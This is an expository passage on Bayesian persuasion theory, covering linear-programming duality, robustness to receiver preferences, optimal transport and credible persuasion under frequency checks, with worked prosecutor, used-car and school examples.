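Information that the receiver already has can only shrink the set of outcomes the sender can produce, because the receiver must be willing to comply whatever he knows. In their survey, Bergemann and Morris consider a government that wants a firm to invest. Conditions are good or bad with equal probability, and investing pays the firm 0.55 in good conditions and −1 in bad ones. If the firm has no information of its own about conditions, the government can get it to invest all of the time in good conditions and 55 percent of the time in bad ones.

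Suppose the firm has its own forecast, which is correct with probability q. At q = 0.6 the government can still achieve everything it could before, because the forecast alone would never persuade the firm to invest. At q = 0.7 a forecast of good conditions would persuade it, and the highest investment rate the government can achieve in bad conditions falls to 46.5 percent. At q = 0.9 that rate is 15.5 percent.

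With several players, the theorem shows only that following the recommendations is one equilibrium, and there may be others. Whitmeyer (2026), in *What it is to Obey*, proves that a designer can always restrict herself to obedient recommendations only if she assumes that the players choose her favourite equilibrium. In one example, two players each have a target action and one of two roles, and the designer wants both to hit their targets. If she recommends the targets without revealing the roles, the players can coordinate on both complying or on both doing the opposite. If she also reveals the roles, one player wants to hit his target whatever the other does, and the other then wants to hit his as well, so both doing the opposite is no longer an equilibrium. This problem does not arise in the persuasion model, because a single receiver has nobody to coordinate with.

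### The sender's linear program

The conditions on π are all linear. Its entries cannot be negative, each row must add up to the prior probability of its state, and the obedience inequalities must hold. With finitely many states and actions, the tables that satisfy these conditions form a *convex polytope*, a bounded shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. Any weighted average of two such tables also satisfies the conditions.

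The sender's payoff, Σ π(θ, a) u_S(θ, a), is also linear in π, so her problem is a linear program and at least one corner of the polytope is optimal. A computer can quickly solve a problem with ten states and four actions, for example, in which she chooses 40 probabilities subject to 10 equations for the prior and 12 obedience inequalities.

For the prosecutor, let x be the probability that a defendant is guilty and convicted, and y the probability that he is innocent and convicted. The judge is willing to convict when told to if at least half of those he convicts are guilty, which means y ≤ x. He is willing to acquit when told to if 0.7 − y ≥ 0.3 − x, and this is true whenever y ≤ x. The prosecutor's program is therefore to

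maximise x + y subject to y ≤ x, x ≤ 0.3 and y ≤ 0.7,

with neither variable negative. The feasible set is a triangle, and its corners are three familiar policies:

| Policy | x | y | Conviction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full disclosure | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Prosecutor's best | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

For a given prior, the share of defendants the judge convicts can vary with the investigation. *The Core of Bayesian Persuasion* (2023) studies which action frequencies are consistent with a given prior and some information structure. In the trial, any conviction rate from 0 to 0.6 is consistent with a prior probability of guilt of 0.3. An observer who saw a rate of 0.7 could conclude that some part of the model was wrong, whatever investigation the prosecutor had run.

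### What the constraints are worth

Every linear program has a *dual*, a second program that looks for the lowest upper bound on the value of the first. Here the bound uses a price q ≥ 0 for obedience, a value p_G for each guilty case and a value p_I for each innocent one. Because x − y is never negative in a feasible plan,

x + y ≤ x + y + q(x − y) = (1 + q)x + (1 − q)y.

The right-hand side is at most 0.3p_G + 0.7p_I if p_G and p_I are nonnegative, p_G is at least 1 + q, and p_I is at least 1 − q. The dual problem is to minimize this bound over all such p_G and p_I.

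For q between 0 and 1, the lowest permitted values are p_G = 1 + q and p_I = 1 − q, so the bound is 1 − 0.4q, which falls to 0.6 at q = 1. For q above 1, p_I stays at zero and the bound is 0.3(1 + q), which rises with q. The best prices are therefore q = 1, p_G = 2 and p_I = 0, and the bound they give equals the maximum conviction rate of 0.6.

An additional guilty case is worth 2 to the prosecutor because it gives her one conviction and allows her to get one more innocent defendant convicted. An additional innocent case is worth nothing, since she already has more of them than she can get the judge to convict. The multiplier on the obedience constraint y ≤ x is 1, so if the judge let her exceed that limit by a small amount, her conviction rate would rise by the same amount.

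The linear program has the same value as the concave closure at the prior. Under any obedient π, the sender's expected payoff after recommendation a is at most v(μ_a), where μ_a is the resulting posterior, because v(μ_a) is her payoff when the receiver picks her favourite among his best responses. Her overall payoff is therefore at most the average of v(μ_a), which cannot exceed V(μ₀). Conversely, if we take a policy that achieves V(μ₀) and merge the messages that lead to the same action, we get an obedient π with the same payoff.

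The dual prices also give the sloped part of the prosecutor's concave closure, since the expected price of a case at a belief μ in guilt is 2μ + 0(1 − μ) = 2μ. In general, the optimal prices of the states define a linear function of beliefs that is nowhere below v and equals V at the prior. By Alonso and Câmara's test, the sender cannot gain if this function also equals v there.

Bergemann and Morris value the concave closure for the structure it reveals, but find that it does not always help solve problems that lack special structure. Their work on price discrimination relied heavily on linear programming. Concavification becomes much harder with several players, because what a player does depends on what he thinks the others believe.

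### Indifference and small errors about the receiver

The positive price on obedience explains why the judge ends up indifferent: the prosecutor uses up all of his willingness to comply.

This makes her exact policy fragile. Suppose the judge dislikes convicting the innocent about 4 percent more than she thought, so that he convicts only if his belief in guilt is at least 0.51. Her message "guilty" still raises his belief only to 0.5, so he acquits everyone and her conviction rate falls from 0.6 to 0. If she had allowed for this error by sending "guilty" for slightly fewer innocent defendants, that message would have raised his belief to 0.51, and the conviction rate would have been 0.3/0.51, or about 0.588, only slightly below 0.6.

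*Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky, 2026) shows when a margin of this kind is enough. The sender knows each of the receiver's payoffs only to within some small δ and has no probabilities for the possible errors. She may choose the policy with the best worst-case payoff, or she may minimise her worst-case regret, where regret is the difference between what she would have earned had she known his payoffs and what she actually earns. The problem is robust if her payoff approaches the known-preferences value as δ goes to zero.

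For finitely many states and actions, Gradwohl and colleagues prove that the two criteria agree. The problem is robust if and only if some optimal policy leads only to "non-critical" posteriors. At such a posterior, the sender's preferred action among the receiver's best responses must satisfy two conditions:

- It is optimal for him over a whole region of beliefs with positive volume, so that she can move the posterior slightly into the interior of that region.
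- If another action gives him exactly the same payoff in every state, she is indifferent between the two at that posterior.

The trial passes this test because convicting is optimal at every belief from 0.5 to 1 and acquitting is optimal at every belief from 0 to 0.5.

A job application example in the same paper fails this condition. A candidate is qualified with probability 0.5 and chooses who will write her references. The recruiter can reject her, offer a short-term contract or offer a long-term contract, which are worth 0, 0.1 and 1 to her, respectively. A long-term contract is a best response only if he is certain that she is qualified, and even then he is indifferent between the two contracts. If he breaks the tie in her favour, full disclosure gives her an expected payoff of 0.5. If he even slightly prefers the short-term contract when he is certain, he never offers the long-term one.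 Her best strategy then leaves him with a posterior probability of 0 or 0.75 that she is qualified, which gets her a short-term contract two thirds of the time and an expected payoff of about 0.067.

The two criteria also recommend different policies here. A candidate who looks at the worst case chooses posteriors of 0 and 0.75. The regret from this policy is at least 0.4 if the recruiter would have offered the long-term contract, while the regret from full disclosure is never more than 0.1.

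Gradwohl and colleagues show that their condition is also equivalent to robustness to tie-breaking. Lipnowski and colleagues had shown that persuasion is robust to tie-breaking for almost all receiver payoffs, so it is also robust to small errors about preferences for almost all receiver payoffs. But "almost all" refers to payoffs drawn at random, which is not how institutions set them. An official whose superiors punish wrongful approvals and ignore needless delays will approve an application only if he is certain, just like the recruiter, so persuasion is not robust. A venture fund that is undecided between buying shares and making a loan may be equally content with half of each, and if the entrepreneur likes the mixture best, persuasion is again not robust. Even among robust problems, no single δ is small enough for all of them.

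### Optimal disclosure as a transport problem

In the classic transport problem, a planner knows how many workers and firms there are of each type and chooses who works where to maximise total output. The sender's problem is similar, with states in place of workers and actions in place of firms. *Persuasion and Matching* (Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky, 2025) develops the comparison and points out two differences. The prior fixes the distribution of states, but the sender chooses how often each action occurs. The states she assigns to an action must also together make the receiver willing to take it.

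In their model, states and actions are numbers between 0 and 1. Write g(θ, a) for the receiver's marginal payoff from raising his action, the derivative of u_R with respect to a. They assume that:

- payoffs are smooth;
- the receiver's expected payoff has a single peak in his action, whatever he believes;
- in each state, there is an action at which g is zero.

Under these assumptions, his best action is the one at which the expected value of g is zero. Obedience then takes just one equation for each recommended action, in place of a comparison with every alternative. The dual again has a price p(θ) for each state and a price q(a) for obedience at each action, and requires that

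p(θ) ≥ u_S(θ, a) + q(a) g(θ, a)

for every state and action. The right-hand side is the sender's gain from assigning state θ to action a, including the help or harm this does to obedience.

Kolotilin and colleagues prove that the sender never needs to pool more than two states in one message. Consider a message that pools many states and leads to action a. In some of these states the receiver would prefer a higher action, so g is positive, and in others he would prefer a lower one, so g is negative. Across the whole message, g averages to zero. We can therefore pair each state of the first kind with states of the second kind, in proportions that make g average to zero within each pair, and reveal any state in which a is optimal. The receiver learns more but still takes action a after each new message, so the outcome distribution is the same.

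For example, let the state be 0, 1/2 or 1 with equal probability, and let the receiver set his action equal to the expected state. With no disclosure, he chooses 1/2. If the sender discloses only whether the state is 1/2, the receiver still always chooses 1/2.

Splitting a message in this way often lets the sender do strictly better. Suppose she has split three states into two pairs that share one state and lead to the same action. If she moves a little of the shared state's probability from one pair to the other, one action rises and the other falls. Unless the effects on her payoff cancel, either this change or its reverse benefits her. Kolotilin and colleagues call the condition that rules out this cancellation the "twist condition". When it holds, every optimal policy pools at most two states at a time.

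One corollary is that with three or more states, disclosing nothing is suboptimal for almost all sender payoffs, even if the sender always wants a higher action and the receiver always wants a lower one. The lobbyist who funds no study is an exception because her marginal payoff from a higher action is linear in the state.

The single-peak assumption is essential. Kolotilin and colleagues describe a ruler with three castles, one of which is undefended, and an enemy who can attack any two of them. Each castle is equally likely to be the undefended one. If the ruler discloses nothing, the enemy attacks the undefended castle with probability 2/3. If every message narrows the possibilities to two castles, the enemy attacks both and always wins. The enemy's possible attacks have no natural order from low to high, so there is no way to balance one state against another.

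The sender must also choose which states to pair. Suppose the receiver's action equals the expected state, and the sender's marginal gain from a higher action is a convex function of the state. Then there is an optimal policy in which a pair of extreme states never leads to a lower action than a state between them. If it did, the sender could move some weight on the extreme states to the higher action and some weight on the middle state to the lower one, without changing the average state behind either recommendation. Because of convexity, the sender would gain at least as much from raising the action in the extreme states as it would lose from lowering it in the middle state. Kolotilin and colleagues find this pattern in an earlier model of bank stress tests. In that model, a regulator pools the weakest banks it wants investors to fund with the strongest banks, and these two groups receive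 the most funding.

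## What can the sender credibly promise if only message frequencies are observed?

When the receiver sees only how often the sender sends each message, the sender can change which states get which messages without the receiver noticing, as long as each message's frequency stays the same. The receiver therefore responds to each message as before.

To write the credibility condition of Lin and Liu formally, let σ(m) be the action the receiver takes after message m. A disclosure policy λ is *credible*, given σ, if

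Σ_θ Σ_m μ₀(θ) λ(m | θ) u_S(θ, σ(m)) ≥ Σ_θ Σ_m μ₀(θ) λ′(m | θ) u_S(θ, σ(m))

for every policy λ′ that sends each message with the same overall probability as λ does. For the outcome to be stable, σ must also be a best response to λ. This is like a Nash equilibrium, in which each player responds optimally to the other, except that the sender can deviate only to policies with the same message frequencies.

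An outcome is always stable if the messages carry no information and the receiver always takes his best action at the prior, because reshuffling the messages doesn't change his action. Whether any other outcome is stable depends on the sender's payoffs, as two examples from Lin and Liu show. Both involve a large population, such as a dealer's cars or a year's graduates, so the prior gives the share of each type and the message frequencies are shares of the whole population.

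### The used-car seller

A seller has many cars, 30 percent of high quality and 70 percent of low quality. Every car has the same fixed price. The buyer gains 1 from buying a high-quality car, loses 1 from buying a low-quality car and gets 0 if he does not buy, so he is willing to buy if he believes the probability that the car is high quality is at least 0.5. The seller gets 2 from any sale. A car she keeps is worth 1 to her if it is high quality and 0 if it is low quality.

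Without information the buyer never buys, and the seller's average payoff is 0.3. If she can commit, her best policy is to pass every high-quality car and 3/7 of the low-quality ones, which has the same form as the prosecutor's policy. The buyer buys the 60 percent of cars that pass, and the seller gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

Now suppose that the buyer can check only that 60 percent of cars pass. The seller can fail all the high-quality cars and pass low-quality ones in their place:

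| | High, pass | Low, pass | High, fail | Low, fail | Seller's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced policy | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| After the reshuffle | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.5 |

The seller sells as many cars as before but keeps the good ones. The buyer expected to break even, but he now buys only low-quality cars and loses 0.6 on average. The announced policy is therefore not credible.

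The more modest promise of full disclosure fails for the same reason. The sender would pass only the high-quality cars and earn 0.6, but she could earn 0.9 by failing those cars and passing an equal number of low-quality ones.

The seller cannot sell any car in a stable outcome. If the buyer buys after some message, his posterior after that message is at least 0.5. Since posteriors average to 0.3, another message must leave him with a posterior below 0.3, and he does not buy after it. The seller sends the first message for some high-quality cars and the second for some low-quality ones. If she swaps a high-quality car from the first group with a low-quality car from the second, her payoff from the two cars rises from 2 + 0 to 1 + 2. She would always make this swap, so no policy that leads to a sale is credible. The only stable outcome gives her the no-information payoff of 0.3.

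Lin and Liu assume that the receiver does not randomise, although they remark in a 2021 version of the paper that the analysis can be extended to receivers who do. A buyer who randomised wouldn't help this seller. If the buyer bought with probability β after a pass and never after a fail, the seller would still gain β from each exchange.

### The school

The second example uses the same numbers as the first for the population and the receiver. A school has students of high ability (30 percent) and low ability (70 percent), and an employer is willing to hire a student if he believes the probability that the student has high ability is at least 0.5. The school gets 2 when he hires a high-ability student, 1 when he hires a low-ability student and 0 when he hires nobody.

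Under full commitment, the school does best by passing all the high-ability students and 3/7 of the others, the same policy as the car seller's. Its payoff is 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.9. This policy is credible because, to keep the number of passes fixed, the school would have to fail one high-ability student for every extra low-ability student it passed, and each exchange would lower its payoff by 1.

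Without the limit on passes, the school would pass everyone, as in cheap talk. With the number of passes fixed, it still wants every student hired, but it has to choose which students to pass and prefers the good ones.

Whether the policy is credible depends on how the sender's gain from a pass varies with the state. The prosecutor's case, in which a "guilty" finding plays the part of a pass, lies exactly between the other two:

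| Sender | Gain from passing a high (or guilty) case | Gain from passing a low (or innocent) case | Effect of exchanging a passed high case for a failed low one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car seller | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Prosecutor | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| School | 2 | 1 | −1 |

The prosecutor cares only about the number of convictions, so any reshuffle gives her the same payoff and all her policies are credible. This result relies on her indifference about whom she accuses, because the definition breaks ties in favour of the announced policy. Suppose that convicting a guilty defendant took slightly more work and so was worth only 1 − δ to her. She would then gain δ each time she accused an innocent defendant in place of a guilty one. By the same argument as for the car seller, she could not obtain any convictions in a stable outcome, however small δ was.

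### The characterisation

With more than two states and actions, there are many ways to reshuffle messages. Lin and Liu reduce them to a single condition on the outcome distribution. Take any finite list of state-action pairs (θ₁, a₁), …, (θ_n, a_n) that occur with positive probability. Let each state take over the action of the next pair on the list, with the last state taking over the action of the first. An outcome distribution is *cyclically monotone* if no such exchange raises the sender's total payoff, that is, if

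Σ_i u_S(θ_i, a_i) ≥ Σ_i u_S(θ_i, a_{i+1}), where a_{n+1} = a₁,

for every such list. Theorem 1 in the May 2022 version of *Credible Persuasion* then states that an outcome distribution is stable if and only if it is obedient and cyclically monotone.

Neither condition implies the other. The car seller's announced policy is obedient but not cyclically monotone. Her reshuffled policy is cyclically monotone, because she can't do better if 60 percent of cars must pass and the buyer buys every car that passes. But it is not obedient, because a buyer who knew about it would refuse to buy.

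### Why a stable outcome must be cyclically monotone

Suppose a credible policy λ and the receiver's best response σ produce the outcome distribution π. Merging the messages that lead to the same action shows that π is obedient, as it does under full commitment.

Now suppose that π is not cyclically monotone, so some cyclic exchange is profitable. For each pair (θ_i, a_i) in the cycle, let m_i be a message that the sender sends in state θ_i and that leads the receiver to take a_i. For a small enough ε, the sender can shift probability ε from m_i to m_{i+1} in each state θ_i, because all the pairs occur with positive probability.

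Each state still has its prior probability, since the sender only changes which message it gets. Each message also keeps its frequency, since it loses ε from one state and gains ε from the state before it in the cycle. The receiver cannot detect the change, but the sender's payoff changes by

ε [Σ_i u_S(θ_i, a_{i+1}) − Σ_i u_S(θ_i, a_i)],

which is positive. That contradicts the credibility of λ, so π must be cyclically monotone.

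### Why the two conditions are enough

For the converse, take an outcome distribution π that is obedient and cyclically monotone. Let the sender's messages be recommended actions, sent with the probabilities in π. The receiver is willing to follow them because π is obedient. It remains to show that no undetectable reshuffle is profitable, even one that moves many states at once.

Let π′ be the outcome distribution after an arbitrary reshuffle, and let d = π′ − π. The two distributions have the same state and action frequencies, so the entries of d sum to zero in every row and every column. We can break d into cycles as follows:

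1. Find a state that loses probability at some action. Its row sums to zero, so the state must gain probability at another action.
2. The column of that second action also sums to zero, so some other state must lose probability there. Go to that state, find an action at which it gains, and continue in the same way.
3. There are finitely many states and actions, so the path eventually returns to one it has already visited. The part of the path between the two visits is a cycle.
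4. Subtract from d the largest amount that can move around this cycle without changing the sign of any entry. At least one entry becomes zero, and every row and column still sums to zero.
5. Repeat until every entry is zero.

Every pair that loses probability in one of these cycles had positive probability under π. Cyclical monotonicity therefore applies to each cycle and implies that none raises the sender's payoff. The reshuffle is the sum of these cycles, so it cannot raise her payoff either.

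For example, the car seller's reshuffle is a single cycle. A mass of 0.3 of high-quality cars moves from pass to fail, and an equal mass of low-quality cars moves from fail to pass. She gains 1 per unit of mass exchanged, which accounts for the rise from 1.2 to 1.5.

Lin and Liu explain the same idea with tokens that each stand for an equal share of probability. Any rearrangement of the tokens is a permutation, and any permutation splits into separate cycles. If some probabilities are irrational, no equal shares fit exactly, so this version needs an approximation step. Their formal proof instead uses Kantorovich duality, a theorem from optimal transport that also lets the condition be interpreted in terms of prices.

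### How many cycles must we check?

Although the definition allows cycles of any length, Lin and Liu note that it is enough to check those no longer than the number of states or the number of messages, whichever is larger. When messages recommend actions, the decomposition above gives a tighter limit: the number of states or the number of actions, whichever is smaller. A cycle that passes through the same state or action twice splits into two shorter cycles with the same total effect, so if the long cycle is profitable, at least one of the shorter ones is too. With ten states and four actions, we need only check exchanges among up to four pairs. With two actions, as in the car and school examples, checking two-way swaps is enough.

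The same test applies when the sender must give each member of a finite class a single grade. Fahli and Galichon (2026) explain in *Optimal Transport in Economics* that if all the totals in a transport problem are whole numbers, some optimal plan uses only whole units. So a school with 30 strong students, 70 weak ones and 60 passes to award cannot gain by randomizing grades.

With three or more states and actions, checking two-way swaps is not enough. Suppose that there are three equally likely states and that the receiver wants to take action a in state 1, b in state 2 and c in state 3. The sender's payoffs are:

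| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| State 2 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| State 3 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

Full disclosure is obedient and gives the sender a payoff of 0. If she swaps the messages for states 1 and 2, she gains 1 in state 1 and loses 2 in state 2, for a net loss of 1. Each of the other two swaps also loses her 1. But she can recommend b in state 1, c in state 2 and a in state 3. She then gains 1 in every state, or 3 in total, and the messages remain equally frequent. Full disclosure is therefore not stable, even though no swap of two messages benefits her.

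Two-way tests are sufficient when states and actions are ordered and moving to a higher action benefits the sender more in higher states. *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years* (Rochet, 2024) cites a theorem of Saks and Yu that covers another setting. Here, each state corresponds to a row of sender payoffs, one for each action. If there are finitely many actions and the possible rows form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two possible rows is also possible, then every assignment of actions to states that passes all two-way tests is cyclically monotone.

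The three-state example has no intermediate state, and only the three-way cycle is profitable. Adding a fourth state in which every action gives the sender −1/3, the average of the three rows above, makes a two-way swap profitable whichever action that state gets. If it gets a, she can exchange its action with that of state 3. Her payoff in the fourth state stays at −1/3, and her payoff in state 3 rises from 0 to 1. She can make the same gain by exchanging with state 1 if the fourth state gets b, or with state 2 if it gets c.

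### Only the pairs that occur matter

Cyclical monotonicity depends on which state-action pairs occur, not on how often. The school's policy would therefore be credible whatever its share of high-ability students and whatever fraction of low-ability students it passed. Those numbers matter only for obedience, because the employer stops hiring if too many passing students have low ability.

This also means that the average of two stable outcome distributions may not be stable, since it contains every pair that occurs in either of them. Suppose the school follows its best policy for half of its students and fails the other half regardless of ability. Each policy is stable when the school applies it to everyone. The mixture is still obedient, because half of those who pass have high ability. But the school now fails some high-ability students and passes some low-ability ones. It can raise its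 payoff from 0.45 to 0.6 by swapping these students' results, which leaves the number of passes unchanged.

Under full commitment, the sender can find her best policy with one linear program, because any average of feasible tables is also feasible. When the outcome must be stable, an average of feasible tables may not be feasible. But with finitely many states and actions, only finitely many sets of state-action pairs satisfy the cycle inequalities. For each set, we can solve a linear program in which only those pairs may occur, then pick the best of the solutions. A best stable outcome therefore always exists.

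### Prices on messages

Kantorovich duality replaces the many cycle inequalities with a single list of prices. For finitely many states and actions, it states that an outcome distribution π is cyclically monotone if and only if there is a number ψ(a) for each action such that

u_S(θ, a) − ψ(a) ≥ u_S(θ, a′) − ψ(a′)

for every pair (θ, a) that occurs and every action a′. Each of these conditions is also equivalent to π giving the sender the highest payoff among all outcome distributions with the same state and action frequencies.

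We can read ψ(a) as the price of recommending action a. If the sender paid this price each time she recommended a, she would be willing to follow the policy in every state, even with no limit on how often she sent each message.

Such prices make a policy credible. The policy assigns each state a message that maximizes the sender's payoff minus the message's price, so no reshuffle can raise her average payoff net of prices. A reshuffle sends each message as often as before, so the average price, Σ_a P(a) ψ(a), does not change. A reshuffle therefore can't raise her average payoff before prices either.

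Conversely, if cyclical monotonicity holds, we can build the prices from chains of moves. We choose a message a₀ that the sender uses and set its price to zero. A chain from a₀ to another message a first moves a state that currently gets a₀ to some message a₁, then moves a state that currently gets a₁ to a₂, and so on until it reaches a. The price ψ(a) is the sender's largest total gain from any such chain. Under cyclical monotonicity, going round a loop never adds to the total, so we need to compare only finitely many chains.

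These prices satisfy the inequality above. If state θ currently gets a, we can extend the best chain to a with a step that moves θ to a′. This gives a chain to a′, so ψ(a′) is at least ψ(a) + u_S(θ, a′) − u_S(θ, a), which is the required inequality rearranged.

In the school example, we can set the price of a fail to zero. Only low-ability students fail, and passing one of them would gain the school 1, so the price of a pass is 1. At this price, passing a high-ability student yields 2 − 1 = 1, so the school wants to pass all of them. Passing a low-ability student yields 1 − 1 = 0, the same as failing him, so the school is willing to pass some and fail others. The price must be exactly 1, because the school would pass everyone at a lower price and would fail all low-ability students at a higher one.

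No price would make the car seller willing to follow her policy. If a pass costs p more than a fail, she is willing to pass a high-quality car only if 2 − p ≥ 1, which requires p ≤ 1. But she is willing to fail a low-quality car only if 0 ≥ 2 − p, which requires p ≥ 2. At any price between 1 and 2, she would do the opposite of what she announced, passing all the low-quality cars and failing all the high-quality ones.

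The three-way cycle rules out prices in a less obvious way. To keep state 1 at a, the price of b must exceed that of a by at least 1. To keep state 2 at b, the price of c must exceed that of b by at least 1, and to keep state 3 at c, the price of a must exceed that of c by at least 1. Prices can satisfy any two of these requirements but not all three, because the price would have to rise at every step from a to b to c and back to a.

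These prices, which nobody pays, measure what the sender gives up by using a message she can send only a limited number of times. If the school could award one more pass and the employer still hired everyone who passed, the school would pass another low-ability student and gain 1. Fahli and Galichon describe such prices as the shadow values of the limits on each side of a transport problem.

The full-commitment dual also included a dual variable for the obedience constraints, because a sender who changes an announced policy has to consider how the receiver will respond. That variable is absent here because a sender who secretly reshuffles her messages can take the receiver's responses as given, so she may be tempted to depart from a policy she would have liked to commit to.

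When every state gets a different message, the prices can sometimes make the sender strictly prefer to follow the policy. *Asymptotics of smoothed Wasserstein distances in the small noise regime* (2022) studies such one-to-one matchings and shows that the cycle inequalities are strict if and only if the matching is the unique best one. In that case, unlike the prosecutor's policy, the sender's policy does not rely on ties being resolved in its favour.

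### Rochet's theorem, where the prices are real

The cycle condition was already familiar to economists from a problem in which money does change hands. In *A necessary and sufficient condition for rationalizability in a quasilinear context* (1987), Jean-Charles Rochet considered a principal who wants to give different goods to different types of people but cannot observe anyone's type. Type i gets utility b_i(y) − p from good y at price p. The principal wants each type i to choose the good y_i intended for it, so she needs prices such that

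b_i(y_i) − p_i ≥ b_i(y_j) − p_j

for all types i and j. Rochet proved that such prices exist if and only if the assignment of goods to types is cyclically monotone.

As Rochet explains in his later survey, necessity follows from adding these inequalities around a cycle. Each price appears once on each side and cancels, which leaves the cycle condition. Sufficiency is harder to prove, and generalises Tyrrell Rockafellar's theorem characterising the slopes of convex functions using the same kind of cycle.

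Lin and Liu point out that their result and Rochet's use different parts of the same duality theorem. Types in Rochet's problem correspond to states in theirs, goods to the receiver's actions, and payments to message prices. Rochet's result links cyclical monotonicity to the existence of prices, while Lin and Liu's links it to the absence of a profitable reshuffle. For example, if a registrar charged the school 1 for every pass and let it award as many as it liked, the school would be willing to follow its policy, just as it is when the number of passes is fixed. No fee on messages would make the car seller's promise credible.

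Rochet's principal decides which goods to offer and needs only one side to be willing to go along. In the persuasion problem, the receiver chooses the action, so the outcome must also be obedient. This is why the car seller's reshuffled policy is not stable, even though a price of 2 on each pass would support it.

Rahman (2011), in *Detecting Profitable Deviations*, explains why payments and frequency checks deter the same lies. Suppose an agent reports his type to a principal, who can make payments that depend on the report. If the agent lies in a way that changes how often he makes each report, the principal can make the lie unprofitable by charging him enough for the reports that have become more common and paying him enough for those that have become rarer. But if the lie leaves all the frequencies unchanged, his expected payments are the same as if he had told the truth, so no payment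 scheme can discourage it.

This argument may require a different payment scheme for each lie. Rahman uses the minimax theorem for zero-sum games to show that, with finitely many types, a single scheme can deter all of them. Payments can therefore implement an assignment if and only if no undetectable lie is profitable. The undetectable lies are exactly the reshuffles that Lin and Liu allow the sender. With infinitely many types, Rahman needs a stronger condition, because a sequence of lies can become almost undetectable while remaining profitable.

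### Quotas in place of prices

Limits on frequencies are common where payments are impractical. A university may impose a grading curve on an instructor, and a regulator may investigate doctors who prescribe opioids to an unusually large share of their patients. *Quota Mechanisms* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2023) studies such limits when one person makes many similar decisions. It proves that a quota can achieve a given rule, with an error that vanishes as the number of decisions grows, if and only if the rule is cyclically monotone. If the rule is not cyclically monotone, no other scheme that links the decisions can achieve it, even with payments. As with the car seller, the agent could then benefit from permuting his reports without changing their distribution.

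However, prices and quotas require different knowledge. In Ball and Kattwinkel's example, a principal wants an agent to receive a good only when he values it highly. If she sets a price between his low and high valuations, he will buy exactly when his valuation is high, so she does not need to know how often that happens. A quota works only if she does know. Lin and Liu's sender does not have this problem, because the common prior fixes the share of each state in a large population.

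When the frequencies of the states do not match the quota, the sender may send more wrong messages than the quota requires. Suppose an instructor must give five students one each of the grades A, B, C, D and E, but two deserve an E and the others deserve a D, a C and a B. At least one grade must be wrong because nobody deserves an A. The instructor could give the A to one of the two weakest students and grade everyone else correctly. But if he gains more from raising a better student's grade, he will instead give four wrong grades by moving one of the weakest students up to a D, the D student up to a C, the C student up to a B and the B student up to an A.

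Ball and Kattwinkel call this a cascade of lies. They show that under a cyclically monotone rule, a cascade need not involve more lies than the number of types minus one, which is four in this example. A longer cascade would contain a cycle, and the instructor would do at least as well by reporting truthfully along that cycle.

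## When does a stable outcome beat saying nothing?

The car seller and the school face the same population and the same kind of receiver, but only the school can gain from a stable outcome. With two states and two actions, one number explains the difference. Call the states H and L, and the actions 1 (buy, hire or convict) and 0 (decline). The receiver prefers action 1 in state H and action 0 in state L, so he is willing to take action 1 if he believes that H has at least some probability q, strictly between 0 and 1. Define

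D = [u_S(H, 1) + u_S(L, 0)] − [u_S(H, 0) + u_S(L, 1)].

D is the sender's payoff from matching high with high and low with low, minus her payoff from the opposite matching. It equals (2 + 0) − (1 + 2) = −1 for the car seller, (1 + 0) − (0 + 1) = 0 for the prosecutor, and (2 + 0) − (0 + 1) = 1 for the school.

### The sign of D

Suppose an obedient outcome uses both actions. The receiver takes action 1 only when his posterior is at least q, so state H must sometimes lead to action 1. He takes action 0 only when his posterior is at most q, so state L must sometimes lead to action 0. The pairs (H, 1) and (L, 0) therefore both occur, and swapping their actions changes the sender's payoff by −D per unit of probability.

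If D is negative, she gains from this exchange, so no outcome that uses both actions is stable. The receiver always takes the same action, his best response to the prior, and the sender gets no more than her no-information payoff.

If D is zero, no exchange affects her payoff, and every obedient outcome is stable.

If D is positive, swapping the actions in (H, 1) and (L, 0) lowers the sender's payoff by D, but swapping the actions in the mismatched pairs (H, 0) and (L, 1) raises it by D. An obedient outcome is therefore stable if and only if at least one of the mismatched pairs never occurs. Full disclosure produces neither mismatched pair, so it is stable.

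Let g_H = u_S(H, 1) − u_S(H, 0) be the sender's gain from action 1 in state H, and define g_L in the same way, so that D = g_H − g_L. Suppose the receiver would take action 0 without information. An outcome in which (H, 1) has probability x and (L, 1) has probability y then gains her x g_H + y g_L. If g_H > 0, full disclosure gains her μ₀(H) g_H. If g_H ≤ 0 and D ≥ 0, then g_L ≤ 0 too, so she cannot gain even with full commitment. Similarly, if the receiver would take action 1 without information and D ≥ 0, she can gain if and only if g_L < 0. In both cases, she can gain only if there is a state in which both players want the receiver to abandon his default action. So unless D is negative, the sender can gain from a stable outcome exactly when she could gain with full commitment.

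In all three examples the prior is 0.3 and obedience requires y ≤ x. The obedient outcomes fill the triangle from the prosecutor's linear program, with corners (0, 0), (0.3, 0) and (0.3, 0.3):

| Sender | D | Stable outcomes (x, y) | No-information payoff | Best stable payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car seller | −1 | Only the corner (0, 0) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Prosecutor | 0 | The whole triangle | 0 | 0.6 |
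| School | 1 | The edges y = 0 and x = 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 |

Adding the same amount to the sender's payoff from every sale leaves D unchanged. If the car seller earned a commission on every sale, it would appear once in each bracket and cancel, so she still could not sell a car in a stable outcome. A fine for selling low-quality cars can help her, however. Suppose a regulator can check quality after the sale and fines her 1.1 for each low-quality car she sells. Then D = (2 + 0) − (1 + 0.9) = 0.1, and her original policy of passing every high-quality car and 3/7 of the others becomes credible. Her expected payoff after fines is 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.87, compared with 0.3 if there were no fine and she sold nothing.

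### Ordered states and actions

To extend the test, let states and actions be numbers. A payoff u is *supermodular* if, for all states θ > θ′ and actions a > a′,

u(θ, a) + u(θ′, a′) ≥ u(θ, a′) + u(θ′, a).

This means the gain from a higher action is at least as large in higher states as in lower ones. A payoff is *submodular* if the inequality is reversed, and strictly supermodular or submodular if the inequality is always strict. With two states and two actions, the sender's payoff is supermodular when D ≥ 0 and submodular when D ≤ 0.

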